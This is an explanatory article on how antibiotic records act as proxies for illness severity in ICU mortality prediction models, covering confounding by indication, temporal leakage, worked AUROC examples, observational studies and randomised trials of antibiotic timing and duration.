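# Antibiotic exposure as a proxy for illness severity in intensive care mortality models

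## Antibiotic records, mortality models and leakage

A mortality model estimates the probability that a patient will die in the intensive care unit (ICU), before leaving hospital, or within a fixed number of days. Its inputs come from the electronic health record and include age, heart rate, blood tests and, in many models, the treatments the patient has received. Doctors give antibiotics to patients they believe to be infected, and sooner to those they believe to be very ill, so an antibiotic record can predict death even if the drug did no harm. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. The record is then a severity proxy, a variable that predicts the outcome because it indicates how ill the patient is. How much this matters depends on what the model is for and when the record was created.

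### How researchers build a mortality model

Researchers must first choose a prediction time, the moment when the estimate is needed. The model's inputs come from the observation window before that moment, and the outcome is what happens afterwards. For example, in *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) studied 31,142 adults from MIMIC-IV, a research database of admissions to a Boston hospital, and set the prediction time at 48 hours after ICU admission. They used only observations timestamped between admission and that moment to predict death before hospital discharge, which occurred in about 13.4% of the patients.

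The prediction time also determines which patients the model covers. The Boston cohort excludes 1,994 patients who died in the unit before hour 48 and 31,292 who left the unit before then and survived. The model is therefore no use to a doctor assessing a patient in hour three.

Many other models use data from the first 24 hours. *Interpretable Machine Learning for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction in ICU Patients* includes the caveat that its inputs include the highest and lowest values over the whole first day, so a doctor could not have its estimate at admission. This is easy to forget because "first-day data" sounds early, but the term also covers a drug first given in hour 23.

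Next comes the split. The model's parameters come from a training set, a validation set helps the researchers choose between versions, and a test set that played no part in either gives the score. Uddin and colleagues trained on 14,172 stays from roughly 2008 to 2016 and tested on 3,038 others from the same years. They then tested on 10,895 later stays and, without retraining, on 54,696 stays from 205 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. A patient who turns up on both sides of the split spoils the test. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, recall that the researchers behind CheXNet, a well-known chest X-ray model, originally split their data by image and not by patient. (People call this leakage as well, but it has no special connection with antibiotics.)

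### AUROC and calibration

The main reported result is usually the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. Suppose a model predicts risks of 60% and 30% for two patients who died, and 40%, 20% and 10% for three who survived. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and the model ranks five of these pairs correctly. Its one error is ranking the survivor with a 40% risk above the patient with a 30% risk who died. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

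The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If all five risks were divided by ten, it would still be 0.83, but the numbers would be useless as probabilities. Calibration, which the AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk of death, we should expect about 20 deaths. If 40 die, the model is poorly calibrated, however well it ranks patients.

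The Boston model ranked patients well, with AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.900 in the Boston test sets, but its raw probabilities of death were too high until Uddin and colleagues recalibrated them. Because deaths were the minority, the researchers had drawn training batches in which deaths and survivors were about equally common. A model that learned those batches perfectly would give a risk of around 50% to a patient whose real risk was 13.4%. In the outside hospitals, an average of five versions of the model reached an AUROC of 0.825, against 0.788 for APACHE IVa, an established severity score.

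A treatment variable can raise the AUROC by helping to separate sicker patients from less sick ones. Readers cannot tell from the AUROC alone whether that separation came from the patients' physiology or from their doctors' judgment of their condition.

### Why patients in intensive care get antibiotics

Ghent University Hospital has unusually good records of antibiotic use because its ICU doctors entered a reason for each prescription as they made it. De Bus, Gadeyne and colleagues (2018), in *A complete and multifaceted overview of antibiotic use and infection diagnosis*, found that patients received at least one antibiotic in 66% of 10,743 admissions over four years. Of the treatment courses, 58% were for infection and 42% were for prevention. The largest share of preventive antibacterial treatment (46%) was given around operations, for a median of 8 hours. Much of the rest went to patients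 with weakened immune systems, injuries, or stomach contents in their lungs.

Even antibiotic courses given for infection often rested on an uncertain diagnosis. When the Ghent doctors reviewed the bacterial infections at discharge, they rated 59% as highly probable, 27% as moderately probable and 14% as improbable. The laboratory had found a microbe in 56% of the infections.

Antibiotics are urgent in sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, the circulation also fails. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2026) base the timing of the first dose on how likely infection is and whether the patient is in shock. They recommend treating patients in shock immediately, ideally within an hour, even if infection is only possible. Without shock, the one-hour target applies only if sepsis is probable or definite. If sepsis is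 merely possible, clinicians should investigate quickly and treat within three hours if they are still concerned. If infection is unlikely, they should withhold antibiotics and keep monitoring the patient. The panel rated the evidence for all of this advice as very low certainty. The guidelines also suggest using clinical evaluation alone to decide whether to start antibiotics, without also measuring procalcitonin, a blood marker of bacterial infection.

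When a doctor follows the guideline, the time of the first antibiotic dose reflects the doctor's assessment of the patient. A first dose at 40 minutes usually means the doctor thought the patient was probably infected or in shock, while a first dose at three hours means the assessment was less serious.

In Ghent, the attending senior ICU physician decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, without strict protocols but with weekly meetings with microbiologists to review the prescriptions. *Strategies of initiation and streamlining of antibiotic therapy*, a survey of 41 French ICUs, found that half of antibiotic treatments began empirically, before anyone had identified a microbe. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care* describes an experiment in which clinicians from three institutions considered eight written cases. Their decisions to treat varied with the probability of infection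 and the severity of the illness, but also with the clinician's specialty and experience. When the patient seemed sicker, clinicians needed less evidence of infection before they would treat.

### What a course of antibiotics leaves in the record

A single course can leave five kinds of trace, and they are not interchangeable.

- **The order** is the closest to the moment of judgement. A doctor may still cancel it before any drug reaches the patient.
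- **Dispensing** is the pharmacy's side of the transaction.
- **Administration** is the nurse's entry for each dose, and the best evidence that the patient actually received the drug.
- **The stop** is ambiguous. Doctors stop antibiotics because the patient is better or because the illness turned out to have another cause, but a course also ends when the patient dies.
- **Drug-level tests** exist for certain antibiotics, such as vancomycin, where the gap between a useful dose and a harmful one is narrow.

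Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* that orders, prescriptions and administrations may come in three separate tables, and that pharmacy orders may have a date but no time. Researchers have to choose which table to use as the record of antibiotic exposure, and papers do not always make that choice clear.

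Drug-level tests are the trace of antibiotic treatment that people are most likely to overlook. *Therapeutic Monitoring of Vancomycin and Factors Affecting Survival in ICU Patients* reports on 190 patients in Moscow who were all on vancomycin. Among those whose lowest blood concentration between doses was above 25.5 micrograms per millilitre, 63.0% died, compared with 26.4% of the others. Vancomycin concentrations sit in the same table as ordinary laboratory values such as sodium, but a patient who never received the drug has no reason to be tested for it. A researcher who deletes every drug table but keeps every laboratory table therefore still has a record of treatment.

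Researchers most often turn these records into a yes/no flag for any antibiotic in the observation window. Recent mortality models treat other therapies the same way. *A machine learning model for in-hospital mortality prediction* codes ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) as any exposure in the first 24 hours, and *Feature-token clinical transformer for 24-h landmark mortality risk stratification* uses six classes of heart and blood-pressure drugs plus ventilation and dialysis. An antibiotic flag is crude, however, because it is "yes" both for a surgical patient given 8 hours of routine preventive antibiotics and for a patient in septic shock.

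Time to first dose is a finer measure of severity, for the reason given in the guideline. The number of different drugs can be badly misleading. In *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia*, 24.7% of patients who received one antibiotic died, compared with 10.0% of those who received two. Patients had to survive long enough to receive a second drug, so the lower mortality is not good evidence that the drug saved lives.

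Total exposure, in hours or days, is another common variable. Hospitals often count "days of therapy", which count each drug separately, so two drugs given on one day count as two. This is why the Ghent figure, 1,232 days of therapy per 1,000 patient-days, can exceed 1,000. Prevention made up 42% of the courses in Ghent but only 25% of the days of therapy, so a variable that counts days gives much more weight to real infections than the yes/no flag does.

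Models built for other purposes include more detail about antibiotics. *Benchmarking Machine Learning Architectures for Antimicrobial Stewardship in Pediatric ICUs* (2026), which studies antibiotic management in children rather than mortality, adds drug class, route and past exposure. Past exposure can be hard to compute correctly. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a project that predicts whether bacteria will resist an antibiotic, needed the time since each patient's previous antibiotic. The data files listed same-day drugs first and the software kept only the first row, so at Stanford 53.8% of orders appeared to come from patients who had received an antibiotic on the day of the culture. After the researchers removed the same-day records, the median time since the last antibiotic rose from 0 to 70 days.

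### Two problems with one name

In an invented example, a patient enters the ICU at 08:00 on Monday. At 14:00 a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders meropenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic. A nurse gives the first dose at 14:40, and the course ends on Saturday. The mortality model makes its prediction at 08:00 on Tuesday.

If one of the inputs is total hours of meropenem during the stay, it includes hours from Wednesday, Thursday and Friday, which nobody had on Tuesday morning. This is temporal leakage, the use in training or testing of information that would not exist or be visible at the prediction time. It makes the model look more accurate in the study than it would be at the bedside, where that information is missing. Careful researchers still make this mistake. An earlier version of the Boston model took the total length of the ICU stay as an input, which no one knows until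 the patient leaves, and Uddin and colleagues found this only in a later audit. Diagnosis codes can also cause leakage. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* notes that hospitals finalise them after discharge, and that one such code is brain death, which reveals the outcome the model is meant to predict.

If the input is instead "any antibiotic in the first 24 hours", the model uses nothing from the future, because the entry was in the system by Monday afternoon. But the entry exists only because a doctor had already judged the patient to be seriously ill, so the input depends on clinical judgement. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes clinician-initiated data from data that reflect the patient's physical state. Clinician-initiated data are records that a clinician's decision creates, such as a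 prescription or an order for a non-routine test. The result of that test belongs to the second group. A model that relies on clinician-initiated data may be measuring a concern that the doctor already has.

Researchers agree that temporal leakage is an error, but they dispute whether dependence on clinical judgement is one. Lasko and colleagues list the start of antibiotics among the things that can leak into a sepsis model, but they see no reason why a model should not use information about the process of care, since a radiologist wants to know who ordered the film and why. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) likewise holds that the usual "no time machine" rule does not by itself settle which inputs are acceptable.

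Much of the evidence comes from models that predict sepsis, where antibiotics cause an additional problem. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* calls it incorporation bias, which occurs when an input also helps to define the outcome. If a study dates the onset of sepsis partly by the antibiotic order, a model that uses that order is partly predicting one of its own inputs. Antibiotic orders can also mark when clinicians recognized sepsis, as in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which tests a model from the records company Epic. The definition of death does not involve antibiotics, so results from sepsis models do not automatically apply to mortality models.

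### Which treatment variables belong in the model?

Anyone building a mortality model has to decide which treatment variables, if any, to include. They can leave them all out, so that the model predicts risk from the patient's measurements rather than the doctor's decisions. They can keep every treatment variable that was actually available at the prediction time, because it carries real information about the patient. Or they can model treatment explicitly and state the treatment assumed for each estimate. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) and *Invited Commentary* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) develop this third approach.

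## Why patients given antibiotics die more often

Severe illness makes a doctor more likely to prescribe antibiotics and also makes the patient more likely to die. This confounding by indication can by itself produce an association between treatment and death, even if the antibiotic has no effect.

The effect of illness severity on prescribing is easy to find in data. In *Antimicrobials administration time in patients with suspected sepsis*, a prospective study of emergency patients, those who received antibiotics within an hour of arrival had a median Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score of 5, compared with 4 for those who waited longer. Higher scores mean worse organ failure. After the researchers adjusted for a propensity score, which estimates a patient's probability of early treatment from their recorded characteristics, they found no association between early treatment and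 death, though they could not rule out a benefit.

Adjusting for illness severity is the usual remedy for confounding by indication. If researchers compare treated and untreated patients who were equally ill, illness can't explain a difference in deaths. But adjustment, including matching and weighting, can only account for what was recorded. A doctor at the bedside also sees the colour of the patient's skin, how hard the patient is working to breathe, and whether the patient is becoming more confused. Some of these observations go into free-text notes, but many are never written down. *Implementation of earlier antibiotic administration in patients with severe sepsis*, a Japanese study, acknowledges that the decision to start antibiotics may depend on unknown factors that are hard to quantify, as well as on severity.

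### An example with 2,000 patients

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 ICU patients, 600 are severely ill. 40% of the severely ill die, as do 5% of the other 1,400. Antibiotics don't change any patient's chance of dying, but the doctors don't know this and give them to 90% of the severely ill and 30% of the rest.

| | Severely ill | Less ill | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
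| Treated | 540 | 420 | 960 |
| Deaths among the treated | 216 (40%) | 21 (5%) | 237 (24.7%) |
| Untreated | 60 | 980 | 1,040 |
| Deaths among the untreated | 24 (40%) | 49 (5%) | 73 (7.0%) |

Within each severity group, patients die at the same rate with or without the drug. Treated patients die more often overall because 56% of them are severely ill, compared with 6% of untreated patients.

Medical papers usually report a gap like this as an odds ratio. The odds of death are the number of deaths divided by the number of survivors, which is 237/723 for treated patients and 73/967 for untreated patients. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 4.3, where 1 would mean no association.

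A mortality model with the antibiotic flag as its only input would have an AUROC of about 0.67, even though the drug affected nobody. Pairing each of the 310 patients who died with each of the 1,690 who survived gives 523,900 pairs. In 43.7% of them, only the patient who died had received antibiotics, so the model ranks the pair correctly. In another 46.2%, both patients have the same flag, and a tie counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.437 + 0.231, or 0.668.

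A model that uses only each patient's true severity has an AUROC of 0.78. Adding the antibiotic flag doesn't change this, because a severely ill patient has a 40% risk of death whether or not they receive antibiotics. The flag is only an imperfect proxy for severity, so the odds ratio for antibiotics drops to 1 once the model includes severity itself.

No hospital records true severity, though. Suppose the charts of only half the severely ill patients show how ill they are, and the other 300 have charts just like those of the 1,400 less ill patients. Doctors can still tell the two groups apart and prescribe as before. Among these 1,700 patients, 129 of the 690 treated die (18.7%), compared with 61 of the 1,010 untreated (6.0%). Charted severity alone now has an AUROC of 0.64, and adding the antibiotic flag raises it to 0.72. All of that gain comes from doctors noticing severity that is missing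 from the chart.

### What if the antibiotics work?

Antibiotics save lives in serious bacterial infections, so the example should not assume that the drug is useless. Suppose instead that the risk of death without treatment is 50% for the severely ill and 6.25% for the rest, and that treatment cuts each risk by a fifth, to the same 40% and 5% as before. The doctors still prescribe exactly as they did.

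Although the drug prevents about 59 deaths among the 960 people who receive it, 24.7% of them still die, compared with 8.8% of untreated patients.

Mortality was 15.9 percentage points higher among patients who received the drug than among those who did not. This difference is the predictive association. The causal effect compares mortality in the same patients with and without the drug. If all 2,000 received it, 15.5% would die, and if none did, 19.4% would, so the causal effect is a reduction of 3.9 points.

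A model that gives treated patients a risk of 24.7% is perfectly calibrated in this example. Without the drug, 30.9% of those patients would die, because more than half of them are severely ill. Reading the 8.8% as their untreated risk would therefore greatly understate it.

The same caution applies to a coefficient, the weight on an input in a regression model. In a model built for prediction, the antibiotic coefficient combines any effect of the drug with whatever the other inputs miss about the patient's illness, so adding or removing other inputs can change it. When the drug had no effect, adding a single column for severity moved the odds ratio from 4.3 to 1, even though the patients and their treatment were the same.

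### Early and late treatment

Real datasets do not record true severity. *Timing of Antibiotics in ICU Pneumonia*, published in January 2026 by Josef Yayan and Kurt Rasche, covers 7,569 patients from the Boston database. All of them received at least one antibiotic in the ICU, so the study compares early with late treatment and has no untreated group. Hospital mortality was 26.1% among patients whose first recorded dose came within three hours of ICU admission and 21.5% among the others. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds ratio for death in hospital with early treatment was 1.30, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.16 to 1.44.

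That adjustment had almost nothing to correct. The mean age was 63.6 in both groups, the sex ratio was similar, and the raw percentages already give an odds ratio of about 1.29. Yayan and Rasche say that they had no SOFA scores, lactate levels, shock status or ventilator data. (This is odd, as they also describe the database as containing laboratory values.)

A small amount of hidden severity could produce their result. If the drug does nothing and the risks are 40% and 5%, as in the first version of the example, the death rates would match theirs if 60% of the early group and 47% of the late group were severely ill.

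Yayan and Rasche think early treatment probably marks higher baseline risk or clinical urgency. They also suggest that very early antibiotics might increase mortality by obscuring laboratory results and making it harder to choose the right drug, but they cannot test this with their data.

The researchers also could not reliably identify antibiotics given before ICU admission, so a patient who started treatment in the emergency department would count as "delayed" if the next dose came four hours after reaching the ICU. Patients in the delayed group had to survive long enough to receive a late dose, and this immortal-time bias makes late treatment look safer than it is.

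Other studies have found the opposite association. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study by Chanu Rhee and colleagues in *The Lancet Respiratory Medicine* of 99,667 admissions through the emergency departments of nine hospitals. All the patients were treated for suspected infection. For patients in shock, each additional hour before antibiotics was associated with 15% higher odds of death, or about 1.5 more deaths per 100 patients. For patients who scored 7 or more on an early-warning score based on bedside measurements and laboratory results, each hour of delay was associated with 7% higher odds of death. The researchers found no association at scores below 7. *Pre-Referral Antibiotics and Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis in Southeast Asia* (2026) also found that patients with septic shock in rural Thailand had a lower rate of death if they received antibiotics before referral.

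These findings can all be true of the patients studied. Early treatment can look dangerous because doctors treat the sickest patients first, but if the drug works, waiting does harm, and late treatment looks worse. The direction of the association depends on which effect is larger, and so on how ill the patients are and how well the researchers accounted for severity. Rhee and colleagues separated patients by severity before looking at delay, but the Boston study did not.

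Unrecorded severity would normally hide a benefit of fast treatment, so it does not easily explain the results for shock. But long delays can also be confounded. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a study of children with sepsis, warns of confounding by indication in children who received antibiotics within 30 minutes and in those who waited 330 minutes or more. Children treated within minutes may have looked close to death, while those who waited more than five hours may have had an illness that was hard to recognise or may have looked well enough to wait.

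*The association between antibiotic delay intervals and hospital mortality* (2021) splits the delay for emergency patients with suspected sepsis into the time from triage to the antibiotic order (a median of 2.7 hours) and the time from the order to the infusion (0.6 hours). Longer delays of both kinds were associated with higher mortality, but the difference from no delay was not statistically significant for waits of up to 6 hours before the order or up to 1.5 hours after it.

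A model that uses only "time to first dose" combines two waits. The wait before the doctor orders the antibiotic depends largely on how obvious the illness is, while the wait between the order and the dose depends more on the pharmacy, the nurses and how urgently the doctor asked.

The way researchers analyse delay also affects their estimates of its harm. In *Risk of Misleading Conclusions in Observational Studies of Time-to-Antibiotics and Mortality*, Pak, Young and colleagues used records of 104,248 adults with suspected infection to examine four choices common in influential studies. Those studies often adjusted for few patient characteristics, included patients with very long delays, combined sepsis with septic shock, and assumed that every hour of delay does equal harm. The last assumption could mislead because, if risk rises only after the sixth hour, a straight line fitted to all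 the data will still show an increase in risk during the first.

### The number and breadth of drugs

A doctor may add or change antibiotics because the patient is not improving, so the number of antibiotics can reflect how the illness is going. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Association between the number of antibiotic types used and in-hospital mortality*, studied 3,359 patients with stage 5 chronic kidney disease, the most advanced stage, at a hospital in Guangxi, China. The patients were in the kidney department, not an ICU, and only 33 died.

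The researchers matched 31 of the patients who died with 62 survivors of similar age, sex, year of admission and number of operations. Of the survivors, 39 had received no antibiotic as treatment, compared with 3 of those who died. After further adjustment, each additional type of antibiotic went with 65% higher odds of death (odds ratio 1.65, interval 1.15 to 2.49), and each additional day of treatment with 8% higher odds. (Both counts cover the whole hospital stay, so neither would be available for an early prediction.)

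Hu and colleagues did not match patients on illness severity. The patients who died had spent an average of 3.6 days in intensive care, compared with 0.05 days for the matched survivors. The later regression included ICU days, along with ventilation, catheters and the number of microbes found, but this meant fitting eight variables to 31 deaths. Some of the estimates are too imprecise to be very informative. For patients who received four types of antibiotic rather than none, the interval for the odds ratio runs from 2 to 347.

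Hu and colleagues also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the association away. For the number of antibiotic types, the factor would need a risk ratio of 1.89 with both the number of types and death. They call this moderate robustness, which seems generous given that severe illness in the 2,000-patient example triples the chance of treatment and multiplies the risk of death by eight.

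Their other results also suggest that illness explains the higher death rate. Patients received more types of antibiotic if they had more days of fever, more kinds of microbe or more venous catheters, and clinicians said in interviews that they often start treatment because of fever. Hu and colleagues nevertheless suggest limiting the number of types, partly because many antibiotics can damage the kidneys. That is plausible, but limiting them would save lives only if the extra drugs caused some of the deaths. The researchers acknowledge that they could not establish whether a change of antibiotic came before or after the patient got worse.

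In the Boston pneumonia study, antibiotic exposure was associated with lower mortality, probably because patients had to live long enough to receive a second drug. But in Guangxi, the patients who died had stayed for a median of 13 days, compared with 5.5 for the matched survivors, so they had more time to be prescribed antibiotics.

Breadth, the range of bacteria that a drug can kill, carries different information from the number of drugs. A doctor who does not know the cause of an infection and is afraid of guessing wrong will tend to choose a broader drug. Wiens, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *Potential Adverse Effects of Broad-Spectrum Antimicrobial Exposure in the Intensive Care Unit*, looked for harm from broad treatment in 1,918 ICU patients who probably had no serious infection. Their blood cultures were negative and their antibiotics stopped within four days. (The stated criteria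 would also admit a patient whose antibiotics stopped because the patient died.)

In the records from 2001 to 2007, 34% of patients who received a drug active against anaerobic bacteria died within 30 days, compared with 13% of patients on other broad-spectrum drugs. In the records from 2008 to 2012, the figures were 12% and 8%. Wiens and colleagues built propensity scores from 85 variables and sorted patients into five groups by score. No group showed a statistically significant difference in deaths for this or any other category of drug.

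The non-significant results are only weak evidence of no association, because the researchers made 75 comparisons and used very wide 99.9% intervals to avoid false positives. In the earlier records, patients given the anaerobic drugs had higher odds of death in all five groups. Combining the published counts gives an odds ratio of about 1.9, down from 3.4 before adjustment. Adjusting for 85 variables therefore removed much of the association, but the study cannot show whether the remainder reflects harm from the drugs or unrecorded severity of illness.

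Even with all those variables, Wiens and colleagues had limited success in predicting which category of drug a patient would receive. They suggest that clinicians were using information outside the database, or that the choice was partly random. If clinicians were responding to unrecorded signs of severe illness, the adjusted comparison is still confounded, but random variation in their choices would not bias it.

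### When prescribing does not follow severity

Illness severity confounds the association between antibiotics and death only if it affects both who receives antibiotics and who dies. In *Antibiotic Use Patterns and Clinical Outcomes in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients*, Cotet, Mateescu and colleagues (2026) followed 127 patients at a Romanian hospital where severity was only weakly linked to antibiotic treatment. Of the 68 patients who received antibiotics, 19.1% died within 30 days, compared with 16.9% of the 59 who did not. After adjustment for severity and other factors, the odds ratio for death was 0.98.

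Antibiotics do not treat COVID-19, which is a viral disease, but doctors prescribe them in case the patient also has a bacterial infection. In this cohort, prescribing had little relation to the severity of COVID-19: 23.5% of the patients on antibiotics had severe or critical disease, compared with 23.7% of the others. Prescribing did not follow procalcitonin levels either, since 61.5% of patients with low levels received antibiotics, compared with 46.3% of those with high levels.

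Cotet and colleagues say they identified and dealt with confounding by indication. They found more heart failure in the antibiotic group (32.4% against 13.6%), but there was hardly any confounding on their main measure of severity. Whether a patient received antibiotics would be a poor proxy for severity in this hospital, even though severity strongly predicted death.

The study is also too small to show that antibiotics had no effect. It included 23 deaths, and the interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.27 to 4.05, so the data are consistent with anything from a large benefit to a fourfold increase in the odds of death. The interval is too wide to rule out a large effect, although the authors say that their result leaves room only for a small one.

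### Randomised trials of treatment length

Randomised trials assign treatment by chance, so a patient's treatment does not depend on how ill they are. *Antibiotic Treatment for 7 versus 14 Days in Patients with Bloodstream Infections* (Daneman, Rishu and colleagues, 2025) reports on BALANCE, a trial of 3,608 patients in 74 hospitals. At enrolment, 55% of the patients were in intensive care. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to 7 or 14 days of antibiotics and counted deaths within 90 days.

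In the 7-day group 14.5% of patients died, compared with 16.1% in the 14-day group. The 1.6-point difference in favour of the shorter course could easily be chance, because the interval runs from 4.0 points in its favour to 0.8 points against it. The trial was designed to test whether mortality was at least 4 points higher with the shorter course, and the result ruled that out.

Among the kidney patients in Guangxi, by contrast, each additional day of antibiotics was associated with 8% higher odds of death. If this were a causal effect, seven extra days would multiply the odds by about 1.7. Applied to the death rate in BALANCE's 7-day group, that would predict about 23% mortality in the 14-day group, well above the actual 16.1%. This is only a rough check because the patients and their infections differed, but it shows that a forecast could be badly wrong if it treated an observational coefficient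 as the effect of a longer course.

The assigned length of treatment would also be almost useless in a mortality model. As the only input, it would have an AUROC of about 0.52 for the deaths in BALANCE, because no doctor's judgement went into it. But doctors treated 23.1% of the 7-day group for longer than planned, presumably in many cases because they were worried about the patient. A model trained on the number of days patients were actually treated could therefore reflect doctors' judgement, even with data from a randomised trial.

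Doctors' judgement also affected who entered the BALANCE trial. *Possible reluctance to shorten antibiotic duration in Gram-negative bacteremia* reports that doctors declined enrolment for 4,532 of the 13,597 eligible patients, a third. BALANCE also excluded patients with severely weakened immune systems and those with *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common and dangerous cause of bloodstream infection. *Antibiotic treatment for 7 days versus 14 days*, a meta-analysis that includes BALANCE, found no significant difference in deaths but concluded that the combined trials are still too small to rule out a false negative.

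The ADAPT-Sepsis trial, reported in *Biomarker-guided antibiotic duration for hospitalized patients with suspected sepsis* (Dark, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), tested a smaller change in treatment. It randomly assigned 2,760 patients in 41 British ICUs to one of three arms. In two arms, doctors received daily advice on stopping antibiotics, based on either procalcitonin or C-reactive protein, a general marker of inflammation. In the third, they were always advised to continue usual care. The doctors did not know which arm a patient was in and were free to ignore the advice.

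Advice based on procalcitonin tests shortened antibiotic treatment from a mean of 10.7 days to 9.8. Within 28 days, 20.9% of patients in the procalcitonin group died, compared with 19.4% under usual care. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.2 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.3 more, just inside the researchers' 5.4-point limit for calling the approach safe. Advice based on C-reactive protein hardly changed the length of treatment, and its result for deaths was inconclusive.

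ADAPT-Sepsis tested the advice well, but it provides only weak evidence about how treatment length affects survival, because the groups differed by less than a day on average. Both trials also compared longer courses with shorter ones. Everyone in BALANCE was due at least a week of antibiotics, and everyone in ADAPT-Sepsis had already started them. Neither trial therefore measured the causal effect of receiving antibiotics at all, which is the effect relevant to a yes/no antibiotic flag. Measuring it would require a comparison with patients who received none, and an ethics committee would be very unlikely to allow that in septic shock.

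## The case for leaving treatment variables out

Researchers who would leave treatment variables out of mortality models argue that a model meant to inform clinicians has to give them information they have not already acted on. If an antibiotic record predicts death mainly because a doctor was worried, that doctor can learn little from it. For example, when a doctor has just ordered meropenem for a patient who looks septic, a risk estimate that rises because of the order comes too late to help with the decision.

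In *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, Smith quotes Donna Tjandra, a computer science doctoral student who helped evaluate such a tool. Tjandra objects that a sepsis model can appear accurate on data from after the clinician suspected sepsis, when its predictions would no longer be much help.

The invented group of 2,000 patients shows how this could do harm. In the version with incomplete charts, 300 severely ill patients, each with a 40% risk of death, had charts that looked the same as those of 1,400 others. The doctors treated 270 of the 300 and missed the other 30, the patients a warning could help most. Without an antibiotic flag, a model can only assign all 1,700 their average risk, 11.2%. With the flag, the estimate rises to 18.7% for treated patients and falls to 6.0% for untreated ones, including the 30. The flag improves the AUROC but moves the estimate for those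 30 patients further from their true risk of 40%.

Without the antibiotic flag, the model would give those 30 patients the same estimated risk of death as 1,670 others. That estimate would still be too low for them, but less so than with the flag included.

### Predicting death from hospital bills

The main evidence for this view comes from Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues. They suspected that models of hospital outcomes mostly pick up what doctors already think, so they used a database of American hospital charges, which mainly reflect doctors' actions and include no vital signs, laboratory results or notes. Their data covered 42.9 million admissions of more than one day at 973 hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The patients were not limited to those in intensive care, and 1.74% of the admissions ended in death.

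The researchers built three sets of models. The simplest used only demographics such as age, gender and type of insurance. The next set added information known on admission, including whether the case was an emergency and the admitting doctor's specialty. The fullest set added every charge from the first calendar day. A sample bill for a patient with a heart attack lists a chest X-ray, a blood culture, a lactate test, two tests for troponin (a marker of heart damage) and the antibiotic moxifloxacin, given by drip and as a tablet. The inputs therefore included antibiotic exposure, but the researchers did not measure its contribution separately.

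Models using first-day charges predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used full records, including vital signs, laboratory results and notes. The billing models also came fairly close on readmission within 30 days (0.71 against 0.77) and on long stays (0.82 against 0.86). *Behind the paper*, the team's short account of the work, reports an average of 120 features per patient for the billing data and 217,000 for the full records. First-day charges stopped at midnight, so a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. contributed only half an hour of them.

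Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that other models that score about as well as theirs may be relying on what clinicians already suspect, as reflected in their actions. They want developers to beat these scores before claiming that a model can guide decisions about individual patients.

Their distinction between clinician-initiated data and other data depends on whether somebody made a decision about the particular patient. A white-cell count from the routine morning round involves no such decision, but one that a doctor orders in the middle of the night probably does. Their example comes from a 2018 study by Agniel, Kohane and Weber, which compared patients' survival over three years. Patients with abnormal white-cell counts survived more often than patients with normal counts from tests at unusual times.

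An emergency dose of meropenem is clinician-initiated, but a standard preventive dose before surgery is not, because the definition of "clinician-initiated" excludes routine orders. Bills do not record why a doctor prescribed a drug. The researchers acknowledge that they could not tell which charges came from a clinician's expertise, so their data were not purely a record of doctors' suspicions.

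They also tested whether a known diagnosis helps such a model. They trained one model only on patients with heart attacks and compared it with the general model on heart-attack admissions from 2018. The specialised model did better, although it was trained on far fewer patients. The team's explanation is that the same charge means different things in different illnesses, so doctors' actions are more informative once the diagnosis has been made.

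That is plausible, but models often do better when trained on the kind of patient they will later assess, whatever their inputs. The researchers did not repeat the comparison with vital signs and laboratory results, so they could not show that the effect was specific to clinician-initiated data. They also identified the heart attacks from a billing category that hospitals finalize after the stay, so nobody could have used it to choose the right model on the first day.

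I find no such difficulty in their hypothetical case of a normal test result.

 

A doctor suspects a condition with a poor prognosis, orders a test for it, and rules it out when the result is normal. A model trained on test orders may still predict a high risk, because doctors tend to order that test for patients who do badly. The doctor may then depart from normal care to investigate the prediction, and the resulting records will no longer resemble the model's training data.

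An antibiotic variable can cause the same mistake. Suppose a doctor starts meropenem for a possible infection and stops it six hours later, when another diagnosis explains the fever. The input "any antibiotic in the first 24 hours" remains "yes", so the model's prediction still reflects an infection the doctor no longer suspects.

Even so, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues do not propose deleting the records of doctors' decisions. They grant that billing models could give patients a numerical prognosis and help administrators plan staffing around how ill the current inpatients are. They also describe a clinical check that requires clinician-initiated data. If a model based on a doctor's actions after a lung scan gives a low risk, but a model based on the scan itself gives a high one, either the second model is wrong about the scan or the doctor has missed something, and someone should look again.

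These uses are hard to reconcile with a general rule against treatment variables. A manager deciding how many nurses a unit needs tonight would want to know about illness that doctors have noticed but the charts do not show, and removing the antibiotic flag discards that information.

### Do similar scores mean that models use the same information?

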